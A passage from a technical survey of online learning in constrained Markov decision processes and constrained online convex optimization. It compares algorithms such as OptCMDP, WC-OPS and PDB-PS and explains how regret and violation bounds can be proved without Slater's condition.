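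UC-CFH saves computation by keeping its policy until some state-action pair has been visited at least as many times since its last update as it was before that update, subject to a minimum. It therefore solves at most about $SA\log_2(4S^2AH^2/\varepsilon)$ linear programs. For a problem the size of the streaming example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is roughly 900 for the entire run, whereas OptCMDP would solve one program per episode.

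The unconstrained algorithm that UC-CFH builds on also requires each candidate model to have nearly the same standard deviations as the data. A linear program cannot express this condition, so Kalagarla and colleagues drop it, which makes their bound quadratic in $N$ instead of linear.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, explain a related loss in the regret bounds from OptCMDP-style proofs. The best possible regret in an ordinary MDP is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Multiplying the total transition error by $H$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$. Sharper proofs for ordinary MDPs use the fact that an optimal policy is optimal from every state and step onward, or that backward planning keeps the value estimate for step $h+1$ statistically separate from the transition estimate for step $h$. Neither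 property holds when a linear program chooses the whole policy at once to meet a limit on total cost.

Liu and colleagues therefore replace the LP with a primal-dual loop inside each planning step. Backward planning works again for a fixed multiplier, and they round multipliers to a finite grid so that the statistical argument can cover all of them. For relaxed feasibility they need $\tilde O(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, which matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs. Slightly loosening the limit removes $\zeta$ from this bound, as in the work of Vaswani and colleagues. For strict feasibility they need $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2))$ episodes. Their single algorithm listing covers both targets and takes $\zeta$ as an input. The factor $H^3$ is not directly comparable with the $H^2$ of Kalagarla and colleagues, whose transition probabilities stay the same at every step, which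 lets a learner pool data from the whole episode.

### What the linear program costs

OptCMDP's first limitation is the size of its linear program. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the extended LP has 200 million variables, and the learner solves a new one before every episode. OptCMDP-bonus reduces the number of variables to 200,000, but its constant term is much larger.

Both versions are also limited to tabular problems. Their programs have a variable for every state and action, and their confidence intervals shrink only when the learner returns to the same state-action pair at the same step, so they are no use when states are images or continuous measurements. This restriction comes from the LP method, not from dropping Slater's condition. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) efficiently achieves bounds of order $\sqrt K$ without the condition in models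 that are linear in known features. Within tabular problems, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) extends slack-free bounds of the same order beyond the fixed setting of OptCMDP.

OptCMDP's remaining drawback is that it may break the limits many times while learning, mostly early on, when wide confidence intervals lead it to underestimate the costs of some actions. A violation bound of order $\sqrt K$ ensures only that the average excess per episode tends to zero. Bura and colleagues ran OptCMDP on the streaming problem and on a three-state problem, averaging over 20 runs. In both, its regret was low but it violated the constraint substantially.

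DOPE avoids violations with high probability by being pessimistic about costs, where OptCMDP is optimistic. It plans with the top of each cost interval, adds a penalty for uncertain transitions, and enlarges the reward bonus so that the pessimism does not stop exploration. Early in the run, these pessimistic costs may rule out every policy, so the learner needs a baseline policy that is safe by a known margin $d$. It plays this policy for the first $\tilde O(S^2AH^4/d^2)$ episodes. The regret bound is $\tilde O(SH^3\sqrt{AK}/d)$.

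With a single constraint, $d$ is at most $\zeta$, so the guarantee again depends on slack through an assumption, an input and a factor in the bound. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) still assumes a known strictly feasible policy to satisfy the constraints from the first episode. No such policy exists when the slack is zero, but OptCMDP's guarantee still holds because it allows the learner to exceed the limits while learning which policies satisfy them.

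## WC-OPS: adversarial rewards and constraints without a multiplier

OptCMDP estimates rewards and costs by averaging over past episodes, which works only if every episode follows the same distributions. In the harder adversarial model, rewards and costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and the learner competes with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Adversarial rewards are manageable, but adversarial costs face an impossibility result that does not depend on slack.

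### An impossibility that slack does not remove

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can always keep both regret and violation sublinear if the comparison policy has to satisfy the limit only on average over the whole run. Sublinear means growing more slowly than the number of episodes $T$ (the $K$ of the earlier bounds).

The counterexample has one state, two actions and a limit of 0 on the average cost. The risky action always has reward 1, and its cost is $-1$ in good rounds and $+1$ in bad rounds. The cautious action always has cost $-1$, and its reward is 0 in good rounds and $-1$ in bad rounds. If at least half the rounds are good, always playing the risky action satisfies the limit in hindsight and has an average reward of 1.

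The adversary begins with bad rounds and continues until the risky action makes up at most 3/4 of the learner's choices so far. It then supplies as many good rounds as there were bad rounds in that phase, and starts again. Each bad phase must end if the learner respects the limit, because playing the risky action more than 3/4 of the time in an endless run of bad rounds gives an average cost above 1/2. After each good phase, exactly half of all rounds have been good, so the benchmark is 1. The risky share was at most 3/4 when the good phase began, and the phase is no longer than everything before it, so the risky share and the average reward are both at most 7/8 when it ends. Regret at these times is therefore at least $T/8$.

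During a bad phase, the learner cannot know whether later good rounds will make up for the risky action's costs. Slack does not help, even though the cautious action's cost is 1 below the limit in every round, the largest margin possible when costs lie between $-1$ and 1. Mannor and colleagues also found the best possible guarantee for a single constraint. In this game, it guarantees an average reward of $1-q$ when a share $q$ of the rounds is bad, which is 1/2 instead of 1 when $q=1/2$.

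### One episode of the algorithm

Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search (WC-OPS), the algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, is a "best of both worlds" method, which means it adapts to stochastic or adversarial costs without the user having to know which case applies. It competes with the true constrained optimum when the costs are stochastic (drawn from fixed distributions) and with a fraction of the unconstrained optimum when they are adversarial.

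Rewards may be adversarial in either case. Transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, costs $g_{t,i}(s,a)$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the limit on each expected total cost is $0$. The learner sees rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits.

The learner enters episode $t$ with an occupancy measure $\hat q_t$ and plays the corresponding policy. It then estimates the loss $1-r_t(s,a)$ of each visited pair by

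$$\hat\ell_t(s,a) = \frac{1-r_t(s,a)}{u_t(s,a)+\gamma}$$

and sets the estimate to 0 for all other pairs. Here $u_t(s,a)$ is the highest probability of visiting the pair under any transition model in the confidence set, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. Dividing by the probability compensates for rare visits: a loss of 0.5 at a pair with $u_t=0.1$ counts as nearly 5, but only in about one episode in ten. Because $u_t$ is at least the true probability, the estimates are slightly too low on average, which encourages exploration. The constant $\gamma$ keeps any single estimate below $1/\gamma$.

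Next the learner updates its cost estimates at the visited pairs:

$$\hat g_{t,i}(s,a) = (1-\beta)\,\hat g_{t-1,i}(s,a) + \beta\, g_{t,i}(s,a), \qquad \beta = \frac{1+\Gamma_{t,i}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the pair so far. The term $\Gamma_{t,i}$ is zero as long as the total observed cost of constraint $i$ is below the threshold

$$B_t = 21\,HX\sqrt{2tA\,\ln\frac{2mT^2XA}{\delta}}.$$

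$X$ counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so $X$ is about $SH$. Above the threshold, $\Gamma_{t,i}$ equals the excess, capped at $B_t$. The estimate is the plain average of all observed costs when $\Gamma_{t,i}=0$, and recent costs get more weight as $\Gamma_{t,i}$ increases.

*Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) develops this rule for problems with a single state and shows why two simpler rules fail. A constant rate of $1/\sqrt T$ adapts quickly to changing costs, but under stochastic costs its error after $n$ visits is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which leads to a violation of order $T^{3/4}$. The plain average has a smaller error, of order $n^{-1/2}$, but adapts too slowly when costs change.

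The plain average can perform badly when costs change. Suppose a fast action has cost 0 for 5,000 rounds and cost 1 for the next 5,000, while a safe action always has cost $-1$. The learner plays fast as often as its average cost estimates allow, so it plays fast throughout the first half. In the second half, its cost estimate for fast rises slowly from 0, so it plays fast about 3,958 times and safe only about 1,042 times. The total violation is about 2,915, and it doubles if the number of rounds doubles.

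The printed rule for $\beta$ allows values above 1 when $\Gamma_{t,i}$ is large and $N$ is small. The estimate is then no longer a weighted average of observed costs, although the proofs treat it as one. Capping $\beta$ at 1 seems to be the natural fix.

The learner then forms the set of plans that look safe. With a confidence width $b_t(s,a)$ of order $1/\sqrt N$,

$$\hat\Delta_t = \Big\{q \in \Delta(\mathcal P_t) : \sum_{s,a}\big(\hat g_{t,i}(s,a) - b_t(s,a)\big)\,q(s,a) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } i\Big\},$$

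where $\Delta(\mathcal P_t)$ contains the occupancy measures of all plausible transition models. The constraints are of the same kind as in OptCMDP's extended LP. The difference lies in how the learner picks a plan from the set:

$$\hat q_{t+1} = \arg\min_{q\in\hat\Delta_t}\ \sum_{s,a}\hat\ell_t(s,a)\,q(s,a) + \frac1\eta\,D(q\,\|\,\hat q_t).$$

This is a step of online mirror descent. The distance $D$, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes large changes in the plan, and a small step size $\eta$ makes the penalty strong. OptCMDP instead switches to the plan that looks best so far. An adversary can exploit such switches by always lowering the reward of the action that currently looks best. The constraints enter WC-OPS only through the set $\hat\Delta_t$, so it has no multiplier and therefore no multiplier cap that would have to depend on slack.

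### Why stochastic costs require no slack

Mirror descent has low regret against every plan that stays in $\hat\Delta_t$ in all episodes. It remains to show that the best truly feasible plan always stays there. If $\hat g_{t,i}$ is the plain average, its error is at most $b_t$ with high probability, so subtracting $b_t$ keeps every truly feasible plan in the set, as in OptCMDP.

The estimate is the plain average only while the observed total cost stays below $B_t$, and the proof shows by induction that it does. If the estimates have been plain averages so far, every plan came from a set whose errors shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. The total cost up to episode $t$ is then at most of order $\sqrt t$, with a small enough constant that the total stays below $B_t$. So $\Gamma_{t,i}$ is still zero in episode $t$, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

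With high probability, regret is at most

$$14\,HX^2\sqrt{2TA\,\ln(TX^2A/\delta)}$$

and strong violation after any number $t$ of episodes is at most

$$18\,HX\sqrt{2tA\,\ln(2mTXA/\delta)}.$$

The violation bound is strong because, as in OptCMDP, the excess in each episode is entirely estimation error. The theorem requires a feasible policy to exist, but that policy may have zero slack. The algorithm does not take $\zeta$ as input, $\zeta$ does not appear in the bounds, and the benchmark is the true constrained optimum.

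WC-OPS has a violation bound of the same order as OptCMDP's, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of about $SH$ and covers only weak regret. In exchange, WC-OPS allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

### The primal-dual predecessors

Two earlier best-of-both-worlds algorithms for CMDPs use multipliers. PDGD-OPS, from *Online Learning in CMDPs* (Stradi, Germano and colleagues, 2024), was the first, but it requires the learner to see the rewards and costs of all state-action pairs after every episode. PDB-PS, from *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024), requires only those along the visited path. Neither takes the slack as input. Both keep each multiplier between 0 and $T^{1/4}$ and rely on the multipliers staying much lower when there is enough slack.

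The multipliers stay low because the policy updates have low regret over every stretch of consecutive episodes. If a multiplier were very high over some stretch, switching to a strictly feasible policy would have reduced the penalized loss by about $\zeta$ times the multiplier in each episode, so the policy updates would have had high regret there. For PDB-PS this argument bounds the sum of the multipliers by $112\,mH^2/\zeta^2$. A user who knows $\zeta$ can instead impose a cap of order $H/\zeta$, so not knowing $\zeta$ makes the bound larger by an extra factor of order $1/\zeta$.

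Regret and weak violation are both of order $\sqrt T$ times the largest multiplier. If the slack is too small for the bound of order $1/\zeta^2$ to help, the cap still limits the multipliers to $T^{1/4}$. Leaving out constants, the guarantee is therefore

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\sqrt T}{\zeta^2},\; T^{3/4}\Big\}.$$

The second term is a guarantee that does not require slack. The violation bound follows from the inequality for $R+\lambda C$ in the first section. With $\lambda = T^{1/4}$ and a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, the right-hand side is of order $T$. Regret is at least $-HT$, so $T^{1/4}C$ is at most of order $T$, and the violation $C$ is at most of order $T^{3/4}$.

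The two terms cross at $\zeta = T^{-1/8}$, which shrinks very slowly as $T$ grows:

| Episodes $T$ | Crossing point $\zeta$ | $\sqrt T/\zeta^2$ at $\zeta=0.1$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt T$ (WC-OPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.32 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $10^6$ | 0.18 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| $10^8$ | 0.10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.03 | $10^8$ | $10^9$ | $10^6$ |

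A problem with a slack of 0.1 thus needs a hundred million episodes before the term that uses slack is the smaller one. The constants raise this number further, because the proof for PDB-PS uses that term only if $\zeta \ge T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112m}$. Since $\zeta$ is at most $H$, no problem with one constraint can meet this condition before $T = 112^4$, about 157 million episodes. For PDGD-OPS, the constant is 20 instead of 112, and the minimum is 160,000 episodes. In shorter runs only the slack-free term applies, so in practice these methods already had a slack-free guarantee with a slower rate. WC-OPS improves the rate to $\sqrt T$ and, for stochastic costs, bounds strong violation instead of weak violation.

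### Adversarial costs and the return of slack

When costs are adversarial, the plain average may be misleading, and the violation bound relies on the changing rate $\beta$. The plan for episode $t$ satisfies the constraints built from $\hat g_{t-1,i}$, so the actual cost can exceed the limit only through the difference $g_{t,i}-\hat g_{t-1,i}$, the confidence widths and the transition error. At a visited pair, the update rule gives

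$$g_{t,i} - \hat g_{t-1,i} = \frac{\hat g_{t,i}-\hat g_{t-1,i}}{\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ does not increase over a stretch of episodes, these terms largely cancel when summed, and each pair contributes at most $2/\beta$, with $\beta$ taken at the last visit. For the plain average, this bound is $2N$, which can grow in proportion to $T$. But once the observed cost reaches twice the threshold $B_t$, $\Gamma_{t,i}$ is at its maximum and $2/\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt N$. From then on, the violation grows by at most another term of order $\sqrt t$. The theorem bounds weak violation by $61\,HX\sqrt{2tA\ln(2mT^2XA/\delta)}$ after every episode $t$, for both stochastic and adversarial costs.

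This protection starts late. In a problem with one state, one step, two actions and $\delta=0.01$, the total cost after $t$ rounds is at most $t$, and $B_t$ exceeds $t$ until about round 49,000. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, WC-OPS would therefore use the plain average throughout, and its violation would again be at least about 2,900. For a problem the size of the streaming example, $\Gamma_{t,i}$ could not become positive for roughly 4 billion episodes. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

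The bound contains no slack. Reward is another matter, because the impossibility result rules out full competition with the best policy that is feasible on average. The theorem uses the margin

$$\rho = \max_q\ \min_{(s,a):\,q(s,a)>0}\ \min_{t,i}\ \big(-g_{t,i}(s,a)\big).$$

To compute $\rho$, take a policy, find the highest cost that any constraint assigns in any episode to any pair the policy may visit, and reverse the sign. Then choose the policy that makes the result largest. Let $q^\circ$ be the occupancy measure of that policy and $q^\dagger$ that of the best policy with no constraints at all. The mixture

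$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,q^\circ + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,q^\dagger$$

always stays in $\hat\Delta_t$. Per step, its first part has an estimated cost of at most $-\rho/(1+\rho)$. The second part adds at most $\rho/(1+\rho)$, since no cost exceeds 1. The total is at most zero however the costs change. Rewards are never negative, so the mixture earns at least a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the unconstrained optimum. Mirror descent comes within order $\sqrt T$ of that.

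With $\rho=0.5$ the fraction is 1/3, and with $\rho=0.1$ it is 1/11. Even the largest margin, $\rho=1$, gives only 1/2. The margin now affects the benchmark instead of the bound. At $\rho=0$ the inequality still holds, but the benchmark is zero reward. Regret is still of order $\sqrt T$ against every policy that visits only pairs whose costs are never positive, because the same argument keeps these policies in $\hat\Delta_t$.

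The violation bound doesn't require a positive margin, but it does require $\rho\ge0$, because otherwise $\hat\Delta_t$ might be empty. It is not enough for some policy to have a total cost of at most zero in every episode. The learner may have visited different state-action pairs in different episodes, so costs that cancel within each episode may not cancel in the estimates.

PDB-PS measures the margin over a whole episode and guarantees a fraction $\rho_{\rm ep}/(\rho_{\rm ep}+H)$ of the best reward among policies that are feasible on average. If every step has the same margin, then $\rho_{\rm ep}=H\rho$ and the two fractions are equal, but WC-OPS has the stronger guarantee because its benchmark is higher. If the margins are uneven, PDB-PS can have the stronger guarantee. Suppose an episode has two steps, where the first always costs 0.2 and the second can always have cost $-1$. The episode's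 margin is 0.8, so PDB-PS guarantees a fraction of $0.8/2.8$, or about 29%, once $T$ is large enough. The margin at the worst pair is $-0.2$, so the adversarial theorem for WC-OPS does not apply. The WC-OPS paper calls its definition of $\rho$ only slightly stronger than the earlier one, which understates the difference.

Bernasconi and colleagues report that $\rho/(1+\rho)$ matches a known lower bound for single-state problems, even when the benchmark is only the best strategy that is feasible on average. This fraction remains a common target, including in *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026). But the guarantee for WC-OPS drops to this fraction as soon as costs deviate from fixed distributions, even if they do so in only a few episodes.

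Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, replace this drop with a gradual loss. They measure the total drift $C_{\rm drift}$ by summing how far each episode's mean rewards and costs lie from fixed reference values. Regret and strong violation are then both of order $\sqrt T + C_{\rm drift}$. With a million episodes, a drift of 1,000 and an optimal reward of 1 per episode, this is about 2,000, leaving out constants. By comparison, a guarantee of only 1/3 of the optimal reward allows a loss of about 667,000. However, large changes in the rewards alone make the drift bound useless. For single-state problems, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, count only the drift in the constraints, but assume that some strategy is strictly feasible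 in every round.

Requiring the comparison policy to satisfy the constraints in every episode also avoids the impossibility. Under this requirement, PDB-PS has regret and weak violation of order $\sqrt T$ with enough slack and $T^{3/4}$ otherwise. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* uses the same benchmark for bounds that do not depend on slack. These bounds also cover strong violation, but the learner must see the full reward and cost functions after each episode. The benchmark can be much weaker than one that only requires feasibility on average. In the game of Mannor and colleagues, a fixed policy that satisfies the limit in every bad round can play the risky action at most half the time. With equally many good and bad rounds, its average reward is 1/4, compared with 1 for the best policy that is feasible on average.

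### Experiments and computation

The experiments with WC-OPS use small synthetic CMDPs with $\delta=0.01$ and about ten runs per setting, and the results include 95% confidence intervals. Rewards and costs are random draws from two values in the stochastic problems, while in the adversarial ones an online gradient method generates them in response to the learner's policy. The paper presents the results as curves, without a table of final values.

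| Rewards and costs | Compared with | Regret of WC-OPS | Violation of WC-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stochastic | OptCMDP | similar | lower in one experiment, similar in another |
| Both stochastic | OptPrimalDual-CMDP | lower | lower in one experiment, similar in another |
| Adversarial rewards, stochastic costs | OptCMDP | lower | similar |
| Both adversarial | Greedy | much lower, against the fraction | similar |

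Greedy works like OptCMDP but uses plain averages without confidence intervals, and it has no guarantee. The comparisons leave out PDGD-OPS and PDB-PS, the methods whose bounds WC-OPS improves. They show that WC-OPS can compete with OptCMDP on small problems, but they do not test its advantage at low slack because none of them varies the slack.

WC-OPS also lacks a computational advantage of PDB-PS, which updates the action probabilities state by state and never optimizes over all occupancy measures. WC-OPS solves a convex program in every episode, with a nonlinear objective and as many variables as OptCMDP's extended LP. In the paper on PDB-PS, Stradi and colleagues called this kind of computation highly inefficient, and the later experiments don't report running times. Much of the computation comes from the set $\hat\Delta_t$, which changes with every new cost estimate, whereas slack-free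 methods in online convex optimization can use a single projection per step onto a fixed set.

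## Online convex optimization without slack and its transfer to CMDPs

In online convex optimization, a learner picks a point $x_t$ from a fixed convex set $X$ in each round $t$ and only then sees a convex loss function $f_t$, which an adversary may have chosen. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point in hindsight. In the constrained version, the learner also sees a convex function $g_t$ after choosing $x_t$ and aims for $g_t(x_t)\le 0$. Unlike WC-OPS, the methods below keep $X$ fixed and add a weighted constraint function to the loss.

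A CMDP becomes a constrained online convex optimization problem when the decision variables are occupancy measures $q$. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the flow conditions define a fixed convex set. Each episode is a round with loss $-\sum r_t(s,a)\,q(s,a)$ and constraint $\sum c_t(s,a)\,q(s,a)-b\le0$, both linear in $q$. Action probabilities would not work as the decision variables, because expected reward over several steps is neither convex nor concave in them. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) uses this reduction and notes that earlier online methods can solve the problem if the transitions are known and Slater's condition holds. Removing Slater's condition required a different way of setting the Lagrange multiplier.

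### A regularized multiplier

Projecting onto a complicated feasible set can be a hard optimization problem in itself. To save computation, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, project onto a simple ball that contains the set and require only that the constraints hold in the long run. The constraints are fixed and known in advance, while the losses may be adversarial.

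They first show that a fixed penalty $\delta$ per unit of violation fails. For any $\delta$, there is a problem in which exceeding the limit gains more than $\delta$ per unit, as with the cheap third action of the first section, so the learner exceeds it in every round. The penalty has to respond to past violation. For a single constraint $g$, they use the regularized Lagrangian

$$L_t(x,\lambda) = f_t(x) + \lambda g(x) - \frac{\delta\eta}{2}\lambda^2,$$

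where $\delta$ is now a constant and the step size $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The learner moves $x$ down the gradient and $\lambda$ up, so that

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ (1-\delta\eta^2)\lambda_t + \eta\, g(x_t)\big).$$

The multiplier has no cap. It loses a share of order $1/T$ of its value in each round, and this is enough to control the gradients. With $R$ for regret and $C$ for weak violation, the analysis gives for every $\lambda\ge0$

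$$R + \lambda C \;\le\; a\sqrt T + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\Big(\delta\eta T + \frac1\eta\Big),$$

where $a$ depends on the size of the set and the slopes of the functions. The inequality for a capped multiplier in the first section held only for $\lambda\le U$. Here the best $\lambda$ is available whatever its size, and if $C>0$ it gives

$$R + \frac{C^2}{2(\delta\eta T + 1/\eta)} \;\le\; a\sqrt T.$$

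Regret is therefore at most $a\sqrt T$. It is also at least $-FT$, where $F$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Since the denominator is of order $\sqrt T$, $C^2$ is at most of order $T^{3/2}$, and $C$ is at most of order $T^{3/4}$.

The proof uses no slack, but its crude lower bound on regret makes the rate slow. If the loss were the same in every round and had an optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, duality would give $R\ge-\lambda^*C$, and the same inequality would limit $C$ to order $(1+\lambda^*)\sqrt T$. Mahdavi and colleagues thus need no bound on the multiplier, but their bound on $C$ is larger by a factor of $T^{1/4}$.

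Slack matters again in their variant with no weak violation. This variant tightens the constraint by a margin $\gamma$ of order $T^{-1/4}$, which raises regret to order $T^{3/4}$. It also assumes that the constraint's gradient has norm at least $\sigma$ on the boundary of the tightened set, and the regret bound grows with $1/\sigma$. By convexity, if a set of diameter $D$ contains a point with slack $\zeta$, the assumption holds with $\sigma=(\zeta-\gamma)/D$, so the bound can be large when slack is small.

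For linear constraints, a third algorithm achieves $T^{2/3}$ for both regret and violation. A CMDP with fixed costs has linear constraints, but the algorithm loses the computational advantage that motivated it when applied there. A point that violates the flow conditions does not correspond to any policy, so the learner still has to project onto the set of occupancy measures.

### An exponential price

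Later work improved the rates for fixed constraints. For constraints that could change arbitrarily, the best violation rate alongside $\sqrt T$ regret remained $T^{3/4}$ for general convex losses without slack. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) reduced the violation rate to $\sqrt T\log T$ and bounded strong violation instead of weak.

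Their algorithm first divides all losses and constraints by $2GD$, where $G$ bounds their slopes and $D$ is the diameter of $X$. After playing $x_t$, it adds only the positive part of the violation to a running total and computes a price from it:

$$Q_t = Q_{t-1} + [g_t(x_t)]_+, \qquad \lambda_t = \Phi'(Q_t), \qquad \Phi(Q) = e^{Q/(2\sqrt T)} - 1.$$

It then takes one gradient step on the combined loss $f_t+\lambda_t[g_t]_+$ and projects the result onto $X$. The step size follows AdaGrad, shrinking as the sum of squared gradients grows.

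The proof compares the learner with a point $x^*$ that satisfies the constraint in every round. Since $\Phi$ is convex, round $t$ raises it by at most $\lambda_t[g_t(x_t)]_+$, which is exactly the penalty in the combined loss. The point $x^*$ never pays a penalty. Adding up the rounds and applying the standard regret bound for AdaGrad gives

$$\Phi(Q_T) + R \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda_t^2} + \sqrt T \;\le\; \lambda_T\sqrt T + \sqrt T.$$

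The second inequality holds because $Q_t$ never falls, so the last price is the highest. The exponential potential makes $\lambda_T\sqrt T$ equal to $\tfrac12e^{Q_T/(2\sqrt T)}$, half of the exponential term on the left. Subtracting it leaves

$$R + \tfrac12 e^{Q_T/(2\sqrt T)} \;\le\; \sqrt T + 1.$$

This bounds regret by $\sqrt T+1$. After scaling, regret is at least $-T/2$, so the exponential is at most of order $T$ and $Q_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$. Mahdavi and colleagues use an equally crude lower bound on regret, but the left-hand side of their inequality is only quadratic in the violation. In the original units, the theorem bounds regret by $2GD(\sqrt T+1)$ and strong violation by $4GD\sqrt T\ln(2+4T)$.

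Because the penalty weight grows with accumulated violation, the size of the multiplier the problem requires need not be known in advance. If the weight is proportional to accumulated violation, a weight 1,000 times larger requires 1,000 times as much violation. With the exponential weight and $T=10{,}000$, raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the required violation by only about 2.3.

The multiplier starts low, at $1/(2\sqrt T)$, so the start-up period is long. In the two-action example with $\zeta=0.25$, the learner keeps moving toward the fast action until the multiplier reaches 1, and by then strong violation is about 2,120 for $T=10{,}000$ and 30,400 for $T=10^6$. The simple dual method had totals of 1,950 and 187,600, while OptCMDP had 575 and 6,350. The exponential multiplier therefore helps over long runs, but OptCMDP does much better when the costs are fixed.

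The proof needs no slack, so it still holds when only positive violation is counted. Counting this way replaces each constraint function $g_t$ with $\max(0,g_t)$, which is never negative and so cannot satisfy Slater's condition.

The algorithm takes $T$, $G$ and $D$ as inputs. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) removes the need to know $T$. In some settings, violation can also grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) proves that, for functions with smoothness constant $M$, regret of order $\sqrt{MT}+T^\beta$ and violation of order $MT^{1-\beta}$ are achievable, up to logarithmic factors. With $\beta=3/4$ and constant $M$, violation falls to $T^{1/4}$ while regret rises to $T^{3/4}$. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$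 Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving $O(\sqrt{T})$ Static Regret* (2026) reports violation below $\sqrt T$ without this increase in regret.

### Random constraints and the adaptive regularizer

Requiring $x^*$ to be feasible in every round is too strict when constraints are random. Suppose the limit on the fast action's probability is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The point $x=0.25$ satisfies the constraint in expectation and earns 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Only $x=0$ satisfies every realized constraint, and it earns nothing. The proof of Sinha and Vaze does not extend to $x=0.25$, which incurs a penalty in half the rounds, because clipping prevents the other half from offsetting that penalty.

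Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, compete with the best point that is feasible in expectation. They let the queue count negative values of $g_t$ too, and subtract a regularizer $\theta_t$:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - \theta_t.$$

The algorithm weights the constraint $g_t$ by $\lambda_t = \gamma_te^{\gamma_tQ_t}$, with $\gamma_t$ about $1/(12G\sqrt t)$ in later rounds. Here $G$ bounds the size of the constraint values and $L$ bounds the slopes. Each $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier rounds, so $\lambda_tg_t(x^*)$ is at most zero in expectation, as the proof requires.

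Letting the queue fall creates a new difficulty. The price may have been high in the middle of the run and low at the end, so $\lambda_T\sqrt T$ no longer bounds $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_t^2}$. Earlier work on random constraints controlled the queue through slack, since a strictly feasible point pulls a long queue down at a rate proportional to $\zeta$. That argument leads to violation of order $\sqrt T/\zeta$. The regularizer replaces this pull. With $S_t=\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_t^2$, it is

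$$\theta_t = 12\gamma_tG^2 + 4DL\,\frac{\sqrt{S_t}-\sqrt{S_{t-1}}}{\lambda_t}.$$

The proof first shows that the potential $\Phi_t(Q_t)=e^{\gamma_tQ_t}-1$ rises in each round by at most $\lambda_t(g_t(x_t)-\theta_t/2)$, plus terms that total only order $\log T$. Gradient descent on $f_t+\lambda_tg_t$ separately gives

$$R + \sum_t\lambda_tg_t(x_t) \;\le\; \sum_t\lambda_tg_t(x^*) + 2DL\sqrt T + 2DL\sqrt{S_T} + D.$$

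Adding the two bounds removes the terms with $g_t(x_t)$. The regularizer contributes at least $2DL(\sqrt{S_t}-\sqrt{S_{t-1}})$ in round $t$ with a minus sign, and the sum of these contributions is $2DL\sqrt{S_T}$. This cancels the troublesome term exactly. In expectation, the result is

$$\mathbb E[R] + \mathbb E[\Phi_{T+1}(Q_{T+1})] \;\le\; 2DL\sqrt T + \log T + 1 + D.$$

The potential is at least $-1$, so expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$. As before, combining the inequality with a crude lower bound on regret limits the expected queue to order $\sqrt T\log T$.

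One step remains, because subtracting $\theta_t$ removes violation from the queue without undoing it. Actual violation is $Q_{T+1}+\sum_t\theta_t$. The main part of $\theta_t$ is at most $4DL\lambda_t/\sqrt{S_t}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its sum by

$$4DL\sqrt T\,\sqrt{\sum_t\lambda_t^2/S_t}.$$

The sum under the second root grows only logarithmically in $S_T$. The bound on the potential keeps expected prices polynomial in $T$, so the regularizers add up to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Total expected violation is therefore of order $\sqrt T\log T$. With slightly different parameters, Yu and colleagues prove similar bounds that hold with high probability. For strongly convex losses, regret falls to order $\log T$.

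For random constraints, these bounds apply to weak violation. Strong violation of the realized constraints would be an unsuitable target, since even $x=0.25$ exceeds the random limit by 0.25 in half the rounds. The sum of the positive expected excesses, the usual measure in CMDPs, would be suitable, but the theorem does not bound it. For adversarial constraints, a version that clips $g_t$ as Sinha and Vaze do limits strong violation to order $\sqrt T\log T$, but its benchmark must again be feasible in every round.

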